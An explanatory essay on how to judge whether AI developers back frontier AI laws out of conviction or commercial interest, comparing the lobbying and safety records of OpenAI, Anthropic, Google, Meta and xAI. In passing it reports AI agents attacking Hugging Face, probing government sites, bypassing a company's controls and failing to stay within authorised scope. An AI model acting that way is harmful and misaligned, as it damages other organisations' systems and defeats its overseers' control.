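Issue advertising can be even harder to trace, because it promotes a cause and need not name a candidate. WIRED (2026) reported that Build American AI, the non-profit in Leading the Future's network, offered social media creators sample messages about the danger of China winning the AI race, including the line "I'm Team USA!!!" WIRED learned of the offer when an agency invited its reporter to take part. Many influencers don't always disclose who pays them. A creator who posts such a line as her own opinion and hides the payment is astroturfing. If she labels the post as an advertisement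 for Build American AI, her followers know which group is behind it, but they still can't find out who funds the group.

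## How to tell a developer's conviction from its commercial interest

Even when voters know who paid for a campaign, they may not know why. Suppose a developer supports a law that would make every frontier company hire an outside auditor. Its managers may believe that audits prevent disasters, expect audits to burden a rival more than their own company, or fear that the legislature will otherwise require a licence. They could have all of these motives at once, and the company could send the legislature the same letter of support whichever motives they had.

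Opposition can be just as ambiguous. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, points out that people who like a bill may withhold their support to win concessions. In 2010 liberal Democrats in Congress threatened to vote against a major health insurance law unless it included a public insurance plan. A developer that fights an audit law may dislike audits, or it may only want a later deadline.

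### Stance, practice and interest

A developer's stance, safety practice and commercial interest need separate evidence, because each can change without the others.

A stance is the position a company takes on a particular rule, in public or in lobbying. "Supports regulation" is too vague to count, since a company may back one version of a bill and fight the next. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) studied how American companies lobbied on a 2009 climate bill. It counted a company as a supporter only if the company had both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. This excludes companies that only issued a friendly statement, but it could still include one that praised the bill while privately lobbying to weaken it.

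Safety practice is what a developer does to test, secure, delay or disclose its systems. The evidence for it is release dates, test results, incident reports and auditors' findings, not speeches and policy papers.

A company's commercial interest in a rule is the difference the rule makes to its expected profit, which depends on what the rule is compared with. An audit law that costs a developer $10 million a year is a loss compared with no law, but it saves the developer $90 million compared with a licence that would cost $100 million.

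Share prices can help measure a company's commercial interest in a rule. Kennard compared companies' share prices after the House of Representatives passed the climate bill with the prices that overall market movements would have predicted. Manufacturers lost value on average, but in many industries a minority gained, which suggests that investors expected those companies to profit from the bill. This method works less well for AI developers, because some have no publicly traded shares and others, such as Google, earn much of their money from other businesses.

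A company can be said to support a rule out of conviction if its leaders would back the rule even if they expected the company to lose by it. A company can therefore profit from a rule and still support it sincerely. But nobody can observe conviction directly, and a company's support for a profitable rule doesn't show whether it would support an unprofitable one.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

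A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyse a market with one dominant company and many small ones. Suppose the dominant company sells 100 units at a price of 10, with an average cost of 8, so it earns 200. A new rule raises its average cost by 0.5. The small companies' costs rise by more, so they sell less, and the dominant company can now charge 11 for the same 100 units. Its profit becomes

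100 × (11 − 8.5) = 250.

A rule is profitable for a company as long as it raises prices by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

Whether a regulation helps the dominant company depends on the kind of cost it imposes. If it makes each extra sale more expensive, small companies cut back and the price rises. A lump sum, such as the cost of writing a safety framework, doesn't change the cost of the next sale, so it helps the dominant company only if it drives some rivals out or keeps new ones away. The state frontier laws mostly impose lump-sum costs and exempt low-revenue companies from the heavier ones, so the theory that companies seek regulation to raise their rivals' costs gives little reason to suspect developers that support these laws. Some critics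 reject the theory altogether, and *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* considers it no more valid than the widely discarded theory of predatory pricing, in which a company cuts its prices to drive competitors out. But a company that raises its rivals' costs through legislation doesn't have to sell at a loss first, and the government enforces the rule for it.

Kennard's model shows how large the difference in costs has to be. Two companies, A and B, sell the same product, and the price falls as they sell more. A rule adds *a* to the cost of each unit A sells and *b* to the cost of each unit B sells. With simple numbers for the size of the market,

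A's profit = (12 − 2*a* + *b*)² ÷ 9.

Without the rule, each company earns 16. If the rule adds 1 to A's cost per unit and 3 to B's, A's profit rises to 18.8 and B's falls to 5.4. If it adds 1 to A's cost and only 1.5 to B's, A's profit falls to 14.7 and B's to 11.1. In this model, a company therefore gains only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much per unit, not merely more.

Foreign competition makes it harder for A to gain from the rule. If A and B also compete with a foreign company that the rule doesn't cover, A gains only if the rule costs B more than three times as much as it costs A. So an American developer with Chinese competitors has less to gain from burdening another American developer, unless the rule also covers the Chinese models that its customers could use instead.

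Lobbying on the climate bill offers some evidence for the theory. Companies were more likely to lobby for the bill if a larger share of their competitors were in areas that relied on coal for electricity. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a roughly 70% higher probability of supportive lobbying, relative to the base rate. A company's own location made no clear difference. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that companies care about their costs relative to their competitors'.

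Commercial and moral supporters can also end up on the same side. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) names its theory after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists objected to drinking, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the legal bars closed. The moral campaign gives politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriches a commercial group. Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists* quotes Yandle's conclusion that durable social regulation emerges when both kinds of group demand it. He has since applied the idea to AI in "AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism", an article listed on Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page.

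Yandle's theory explains why such a coalition is strong, but it can't show which members are the bootleggers. A single AI company may include both researchers who fear a catastrophe and investors who would welcome fewer competitors.

Finally, a company may accept a mild rule because it fears a harsher one. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, use the term "problem of preferences" for the difficulty of telling a real preference from reluctant acceptance. Broockman's main example is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The National Association of Manufacturers opposed any such programme until the Democrats' landslide in November 1964 made one almost inevitable. It then backed a voluntary alternative proposed by John Byrnes, a Republican congressman. In Broockman's view, the association still preferred no programme.

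Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, replies that many large corporations genuinely supported Medicare, and that historians have wrongly inferred companies' views from the official positions of their associations. Genuine support here means that companies preferred the programme to having none, which they could do for commercial reasons. Historians with access to private letters and minutes disagree about companies' motives more than 50 years later, so a developer's press statements are unlikely to establish its motives on a current bill.

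### How much a costly stance reveals

A simple calculation shows why some stances are more informative than others. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer is sincere, meaning that it would back a good rule even at a loss, and that it is purely self-interested. The developer then backs a rule that it already meets. A sincere developer would do this with a probability of 0.9, say, and a self-interested one with a probability of 0.7, because support is cheap and improves its image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the developer is sincere is now

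(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%.

The observer has learned very little. Now suppose the developer instead backs a rule that would delay its own next product. Even a sincere developer might hesitate, so its probability of support is only 0.5, but a self-interested one would do it with a probability of just 0.1. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 83%.

The second stance is a costly signal, an act that is evidence of the professed motive because someone without that motive would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. Expense alone isn't enough, because a self-interested company would also spend $40 million campaigning for a rule that it expected to bring in $200 million.

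These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows how likely observers with different starting beliefs should think it is that the developer is sincere, after it backs the rule that delays its product. The probability that a sincere developer backs the rule remains 0.5.

| Probability that a self-interested developer backs the rule | Starting belief 20% | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief 80% |
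|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The probability that a self-interested developer would support the rule could be well above 0.1 if the rule would delay a rival longer than it would delay the developer, or if the bill had no chance of passing and supporting it would not hurt the developer. People who disagree about a developer's motives may be disagreeing about this probability. They can investigate it by estimating how much the rule would hurt each company and how likely the bill is to pass.

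A developer's failure to support a rule is also evidence about its sincerity. If we again start at 50%, the probability that the developer is sincere falls to 25% when it doesn't back the rule it already meets, and to 36% when it doesn't back the costly rule. Failing to back the rule it already meets lowers the estimate much more than backing it raises it.

If a developer supports two rules that hurt the same competitor, a single commercial motive could explain both, so the second stance adds less evidence of conviction than an independent one would. Two independent stances, each as informative as the costly one, would raise the probability of conviction to 96%.

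### Five tests and how they can mislead

The most direct test is how much a rule the developer supports would cost it. The estimate should compare the rule with what would probably happen without it, include any harm to competitors, and allow for the chance that the rule never passes. A rule that would cost the company $100 million but has a 1% chance of becoming law has an expected cost of $1 million.

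A company can profit from a rule that looks expensive, so its support for the rule may not show conviction. Europe's carbon market, which requires polluters to hold permits for their emissions, gave major companies free permits between 2005 and 2008. *Market responses to global governance* argues that companies under such lenient rules can profit from international climate agreements that keep the rules in place. A polluter that supported such an agreement might have seemed to be making a sacrifice. Similarly, a licensing law for frontier AI could favour established developers if it automatically approved every model already on sale.

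Another test is to compare what a company tells the public with what it tells officials and what the associations it funds lobby for. A developer that praises a bill in public but privately asks for the penalties to be removed probably doesn't sincerely support the bill as written. But a request for changes doesn't prove bad faith, because some amendments correct real mistakes.

Private letters can also mislead. On February 22, 1965, M. E. Feary, who supervised employee benefits at the NAM, wrote to Byrnes that industry could strongly support five features of his plan. Broockman argues that Feary was comparing the plan with the government's proposal, not with no programme at all. He compares the letter to a patient asking a dentist for a less painful root canal, which doesn't mean the patient wants one. A week earlier, the NAM had urged its members to keep lobbying the House against Medicare.

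Swenson objects that Feary did not represent the association's official position, and the letter does describe what "I personally believe". Trade associations can also misrepresent their members. Chapin (2019) credits Swenson with showing that they often opposed reforms without strong support from their member companies. A developer shouldn't automatically fail this test because its trade group opposes a bill the developer supports, but it is fair to ask whether the developer objected.

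A company's record over time is useful if its interests have changed. In 2004 the electricity company Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement in Colorado. After voters approved it, Xcel found that the requirement was easy to meet and that it hurt the company's main competitors, which ran older gas plants. By 2007 Xcel was campaigning for a stricter requirement. This would have looked like a change of conviction to someone who didn't know about the gas plants.

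A consistent record can also mislead. The aluminium company Alcoa long supported climate regulation, but it also had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, which by 2017 supplied nearly 70% of its smelting. A competitor that relied on coal power lobbied against the 2009 bill. Alcoa may have been sincere, but its consistency is weak evidence of that because its support was never tested by a change in its interests. A change of position doesn't prove insincerity either. Honest people change their minds when the evidence changes, so the timing matters. The NAM softened its position after an election, not in response to new evidence about older people's health.

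Comparing a developer's proposed rule with its own practice can expose hypocrisy. A developer that calls for independent testing but refuses to let outsiders test its models should explain why. Consistency is much weaker evidence of conviction, because companies also have a commercial reason to want their existing practices written into law. In Yandle's medieval example, London's weavers secured a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard. They already met that standard, so the rule mainly burdened other weavers.

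This test conflicts with the test of cost, since a rule that a company already follows costs it little. A good way to reconcile them is to ask whether the practice was expensive when the company adopted it, and whether it did so before a law looked likely. A company can also be sincere in supporting a rule that it doesn't yet follow. It might lose customers by delaying a release alone but still want a law that delayed everyone, as in the earlier example of two developers with finished models.

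The last test is whether a company supports enforcement against itself. A company that sincerely supports a law should accept inspections, published results, meaningful penalties and a regulator with enough staff to use its powers. A company that only wants credit for supporting the law has good reason to resist these provisions, which voters rarely notice.

Strict enforcement can suit a self-interested company if its rivals are more likely to break the rule. A company may also accept tough wording because it expects to soften the rule later. Hacker and Pierson note that employers can make policies more palatable while officials put them into practice, and that American employers softened some effects of the Social Security Act of 1935, which created the federal old-age pension. A developer's support for enforcement is more convincing if it continues after the law passes, when an agency is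 drafting the detailed rules and fewer people are watching.

### Does it matter why a company supports a good rule?

One objection to asking why a developer supports a law is that the law's effects depend on its content, not its supporters' motives. An audit catches the same faults whether the company that lobbied for it wanted to prevent accidents or burden a rival. On this view, legislators should consider only whether the rule is good.

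Medicare strongly supports the objection. If Broockman is right, Byrnes designed his voluntary insurance to limit a programme he couldn't stop, and doctors' representatives backed a separate plan for the poor for the same reason. Congress combined both with the government's hospital insurance, creating a larger programme than almost anyone had expected. Millions of people benefited from the two proposals, even though their supporters would have preferred to pass nothing.

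The objection is right about judging a finished law, but legislators also have to predict what companies will do before and after it passes. A developer that supports a bill because it burdens a rival will probably resist amendments that spare the rival. A developer that supports an audit bill to avoid a licensing requirement may abandon the bill as soon as the threat of licensing disappears.

Motives also affect compliance. A company that cares only about money will break a law or a voluntary promise when it expects complying to cost more than not complying, but a company that believes in the rule may obey anyway. Legislators who overestimate a developer's sincerity may therefore set the penalties too low.

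Self-interested supporters can turn against a law when conditions change. Yandle describes how new technology weakened the demand for rules that had protected AT&T's telephone monopoly, because those rules also kept the company out of fast-growing markets. AI changes faster than telephones did, so a rule that suits a developer this year may burden it after its next model.

Legislators can make these predictions without knowing a company's motives perfectly. They can often estimate its interest better than its sincerity, and a lasting interest may make it a more dependable ally than conviction does. Alcoa's power contracts gave it a continuing reason to support climate rules, whereas a new chief executive may not share a predecessor's beliefs. The risk of reversal can also fall once a law has been in force for a while. Many American employers who had opposed the Social Security Act eventually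 stopped fighting it and redesigned their own pensions around it.

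## Developers' stances compared with their conduct

The tests of cost, consistency between audiences, record over time, practice and enforcement make some explanations of OpenAI's and Meta's stances much less plausible than others, but they can't prove what either company wants.

The table below comes mostly from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine AI companies and lists their positions on legislation up to June 3, 2026. OpenAI's later positions come from its own announcements. "None public" means the index found no stance.

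| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Elon Musk supported it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | None public at the time; now says it supported the law | Endorsed | Opposed through a trade group | None public | None public |
| Freeze on state laws (2025) | Wanted federal preemption; view of the freeze itself unclear | Opposed | Wanted federal leadership; view of the freeze itself unclear | Wanted federal preemption; view of the freeze itself unclear | None public |
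| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed the safety chapter only |
| New York RAISE Act | Says it supported the law | Unknown | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | None public |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | None public |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Praised an earlier draft; view of the bill unknown | Unknown; wrote its own bill | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

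Trade groups don't always speak for every member, so the entries for Google and Meta are less certain than a signed letter would be. The last row is mostly empty because developers have said little in public about the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, quotes only members of Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, but CCIA, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, was not among them.

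### OpenAI

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate committee to license AI models above a certain capability level and to require outside audits. The company openly advocated licensing that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But in Europe, OpenAI lobbied officials to weaken the draft AI Act, according to a TIME report cited in the index. The company argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Abiri also cites a report that Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules were too onerous.

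These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a government could require licenses for more capable future models while regulating GPT-4 lightly. But that combination would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, because the strict rules would have applied mainly to models that did not yet exist, not to the one it was selling.

OpenAI then moved away from supporting strict rules. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, objecting to outside evaluations and incident reporting among other things. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and the company asked for federal preemption of state laws.

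OpenAI's record on SB 53 is in dispute. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, counts it among the laws OpenAI has supported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). But *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, denied that year that it had opposed the bill. The accounts differ because OpenAI argued against the bill's approach in a public letter in August 2025, urging Governor Newsom to align California with federal and international frameworks instead of adding state requirements. OpenAI now supports the law, but it did not publicly support the bill before it passed.

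OpenAI changed course within weeks in 2026. In early June, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman would ask Congress for more government testing but not for approval before release. OpenAI also published a blueprint for federal law that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for describing preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would need. On July 15, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) warned of "policy creep" in the states and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

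Five days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that by July 29 Altman supported legislation to slow AI development. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing. On September 9 it called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, including the two auditing laws. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could still encourage Newsom to sign them but came too late to help them through committee.

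Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if they eventually applied to more companies, but that they might also be needed. OpenAI made a similar point about small companies in its 2025 letter, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. But SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and Lehane wants federal safety rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. If legislators keep such a threshold, the rules are more likely to burden a large rival whose monitoring is weak than a start-up.

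OpenAI told California that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The rules are therefore burdensome in general, but they would add little burden for OpenAI now because it has already done much of what they would require. The company also adopted these safeguards after an accident, so they are weaker evidence of conviction than if it had acted unprompted.

OpenAI's September proposals leave enforcement vague. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* says they include mandatory pre-deployment alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. But in his post, Lehane describes such a test only as something OpenAI introduced for its own model, Astra. He mentions no penalties and does not specify who could order a developer to stop.

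OpenAI attributes its new positions to a jump in what its models can do. Critics can point to its need to repair its reputation and to the stock market listing it is preparing, which The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) mentions. The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI both evidence of danger and a reason to look responsible, so the timing fits both explanations. OpenAI had opposed government approval before release since 2025, and its September post did not propose it. This unchanged position may be more revealing than the timing, because approval is probably the rule that would burden the company most.

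### Anthropic

Anthropic has supported more of these rules than the other four companies, though sometimes only after asking for weaker ones. In July 2024 it told California legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. Among other changes, it wanted the state to penalise developers mainly after a catastrophe, rather than for poor precautions beforehand. The legislature made many of the changes, and in August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic therefore did badly on accepting enforcement, but it still backed the weakened bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

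Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 is less informative, because the company had published a safety framework since 2023 and a law requiring one would change little for it. Legislators had also removed the bill's audit requirement by then. Illinois restored that requirement in its 2026 law, which Anthropic also endorsed, but according to the index, the company had already committed to third-party audits in its own framework.

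Opposing the 2025 freeze was riskier because the White House supported it and could harm a company that sells to the government. Anthropic was also the only one of the five companies that the index records as opposing federal efforts to override state laws that year. However, it later wrote that frontier safety is best handled federally, so it was objecting to a freeze without adequate federal rules, not to preemption itself.

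In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, makes a similar charge against large AI companies in general. Mistral is one of the smaller competitors that such a strategy would harm, so he has a commercial interest in making the charge.

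Amodei replied within days that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that SB 53 spared small companies, and that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard. The point about small companies answers the specific charge well. SB 53 could still give Anthropic an advantage over large rivals with weaker safety practices, but only a small one, because complying costs those rivals little.

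Under Carpenter's test, Sacks's accusation also requires evidence that the company's influence moved policy against the public interest. SB 53 became less demanding as it went through the legislature, and Sacks identified no provision that Anthropic had obtained against the public interest. Objecting to the whole law on the grounds that states should not regulate AI at all is a disagreement about what the public interest is, not evidence of capture.

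Anthropic's draft federal bill gives critics stronger grounds for criticism. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company shared it privately with members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. It would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

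The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The FRONTIER Act is stricter because it would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order before a hearing.

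These limits would benefit Anthropic directly, since under them the Commerce Department would apparently have had to persuade a judge before forcing the company to withdraw Fable 5 in June. The lack of due process in that case is a real fault in the government's powers, so there is also a principled reason for the limits. The draft's text doesn't show whether self-interest or principle mattered more to Anthropic.

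The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in June Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air safety. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it. Under the November draft, by contrast, a developer could release a model unless a judge stopped it.

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. According to ANI, Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman pledged to match it. That promise carries a risk for Anthropic, because outsiders may find faults that the company would have preferred to fix quietly. Coordination would put it at less of a competitive disadvantage, since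 its rivals would have to slow down too. Ten days later Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The launch is consistent with the essay's call for joint restraint, but it shows how little that call commits Anthropic to do on its own.

Anthropic also made a sacrifice outside the debate about legislation when, according to the index, it lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models. It cited concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Publicity may have offset part of the loss, but few purely commercial companies would risk a quarrel with the Defense Department. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic holds to some limits on how others use its models, but weaker evidence of what rules it would accept for itself. The index's reviewers criticised its other military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school.

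### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's leaders differ on the dangers of AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has compared AI risk with climate change and said it should be taken as seriously. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a 2025 summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The company's lobbying is closer to Pichai's view. Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, and TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, argued that SB 53 was too broad and that its disclosure requirements could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

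That security argument has some merit, since a detailed report on a model's defences could help an attacker. But SB 53 allows developers to withhold sensitive details from their published documents, so the argument supports careful redaction more than rejecting the bill.

Google signed the EU code of practice in 2025 while complaining that it could slow AI development in Europe. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the AI Act, which is mandatory. A signature from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that the company likes the rules.

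Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta had earlier lobbied European officials to exempt open-source systems, which suited its practice of publishing models for anyone to download. In the United States, it opposed the RAISE Act through several groups. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* also names Meta as a supporter of a Republican plan to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. The list includes TechNet but does not name Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

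Meta has been more consistent across audiences than OpenAI or Google. It has opposed binding rules publicly, through lobbying and with $45 million in election funding. Meta could sincerely believe the rules are bad and also profit from defeating them.

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, long before he founded xAI, and publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, even though xAI would have had to comply with it. Both suggest conviction. Since then, xAI has taken no public position on most frontier bills. It signed only the safety chapter of the EU code, calling other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright terms an overreach. It also sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Signing only the safety chapter is consistent with Musk's long concern with catastrophic risk, but xAI's safety practice is at odds with that concern.

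### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators, from tests of dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. A panel of seven experts then grades companies from A to F in six areas. The experts grade only the areas they know and decide how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

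The winter scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The bottom row repeats the scores Wang and colleagues gave companies on their 2023 promises to the White House.

| Rating | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, winter 2025 | 2.31 | 2.67 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Index, summer 2026 | 2.28 | 2.66 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
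| Summer 2026 without the area that includes policy (estimate) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| White House promises, end of 2024 | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | Did not sign |

Anthropic has the highest overall grade, which is only a C+. The index found no meaningful safety team at xAI, which for the first time did not return the institute's survey.

The index needs some correction before it can serve as a neutral measure of practice, because one of its six areas includes companies' policy positions. The grading guide for that area reserves an A for a company that, among other things, "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". A company can therefore raise its safety rating by supporting regulation, so any link between high ratings and support for regulation partly reflects the grading criteria. The estimate in the table excludes that area and averages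 the letter grades for the other five. The scores drop, partly because letter grades are less precise than the original marks, but the ranking stays the same.

The raters also have their own interests. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and one indicator is whether companies endorsed its statement calling for a ban. Sneha Revanur, a member of the panel, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 and, like the institute, received a subpoena from OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, the top-ranked company. The American Bazaar reports that Musk also supported the institute early on, but his company xAI did not receive a good grade. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether removing one reviewer would change the ranking.

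Like the scores for the White House promises, the index depends mainly on what companies publish, so it can't assess, for example, how well a company protects its model weights. Its evidence also predates the news in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The gap between xAI's and Anthropic's ratings is large enough to take seriously, but the ratings can't establish whether OpenAI or Google is safer.

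### Pauses and withheld releases

The four highest-rated American companies have all weakened earlier promises to stop their own work if their models approached danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. According to the index, no company offered to slow or pause first.

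OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its own work that summer. In August it paused internal work on Astra that lacked new security controls. It also suspended some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. After another agent bypassed the company's controls on September 20, OpenAI paused training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools. Reuters reported a week later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

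Anthropic had already restricted Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities, and offered the public a successor with safeguards. In August it reported that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August without announcing similar restraint.

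The shelved release is the strongest of these signals, because rivals were launching new models at the time. But a self-interested company might have made the same choice, because a model that ignores its limits could damage customers' systems, and OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over earlier damage. These decisions show that developers will accept delays when a particular model worries them, but not that a developer would stop if its own model seemed safe and only the industry's overall pace was dangerous.

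### Incident disclosure and an alleged breach of SB 53

OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after the platform announced the attack, which suggests poor monitoring more than concealment. Anthropic's first break-in happened in April, and the company disclosed it at the end of July. That delay is harder to judge because it depends largely on when the company discovered the break-ins. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also probed American government sites during the summer.

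The companies' written procedures differ more clearly. The index credits Anthropic with a published process for deciding whether an incident is serious, assembling a response team and reporting to the authorities by the legal deadline. In its spring 2026 survey response, OpenAI indicated that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. SB 53 had required the company to report critical safety incidents since January, so its internal policy appears to have lagged behind the law.

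OpenAI has since asked for a stricter rule that would require developers to give affected organisations prompt written notice when a model gets past their security without permission and materially accesses, changes or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which probably falls outside SB 53's definition of a critical incident. A failed attempt to break into a government site might still go unreported, because the proposal covers only successful access.

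The main public allegation of a breach of SB 53 comes from the Midas Project, which says OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the misalignment protections its framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

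Vague wording helps a developer under SB 53 much as it does in a voluntary promise. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to clarify the wording before a release, because an interpretation offered only after a complaint is hard to tell from an excuse.

### Whether better practice goes with support for stricter rules

Developers with better safety ratings seem to have been more supportive of Illinois' audit law. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two best ratings, endorsed it. Trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed it, and xAI took no position. The rank correlation between ratings and support is about 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

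Five companies are too few to trust that figure. There are

5! ÷ (2! × 2! × 1!) = 30

ways to distribute two endorsements, two oppositions and one silence among them. In 5 of the 30, support matches the ratings at least as well as it did in Illinois. If the companies had drawn their positions from a hat, a match this good would therefore have appeared one time in six.

The correlation also depends on which bill is chosen. For SB 1047, with the same 2026 ratings, it is slightly negative, about −0.22. Anthropic and Musk supported that bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. Adding more bills would not solve the problem, because a company's positions on different bills are related and companies in the same trade group often share a position.

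Even a perfect correlation between developers' stances and their conduct would not show what caused it. A careful company may support strict rules because it cares about safety, or because it already complies and its rivals do not. Laws can also improve the conduct of companies that opposed them. The index found that Meta and four other developers published or expanded safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta's rating rose while the company was still resisting regulation.

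Commercial position explains some of the changes in stance. OpenAI favoured licensing when it had a clear lead, opposed state rules when they threatened its current products, and asked for mandatory rules after a damaging accident. Anthropic's draft would limit a power that the government had just used against the company. Meta resisted rules that made publishing models harder. Other stances are harder to explain this way. Anthropic opposed the freeze although a light federal regime would have spared it costs, and Musk backed SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI. He may have hoped that the bill would slow the companies then ahead of him, but the same motive could explain support from any developer that was behind.

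Congress now gives all five companies another reason to sound cooperative. According to Lau and colleagues, incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A developer that first supports a rule after the November election deserves less credit than one that supported it when Congress was unlikely to act.

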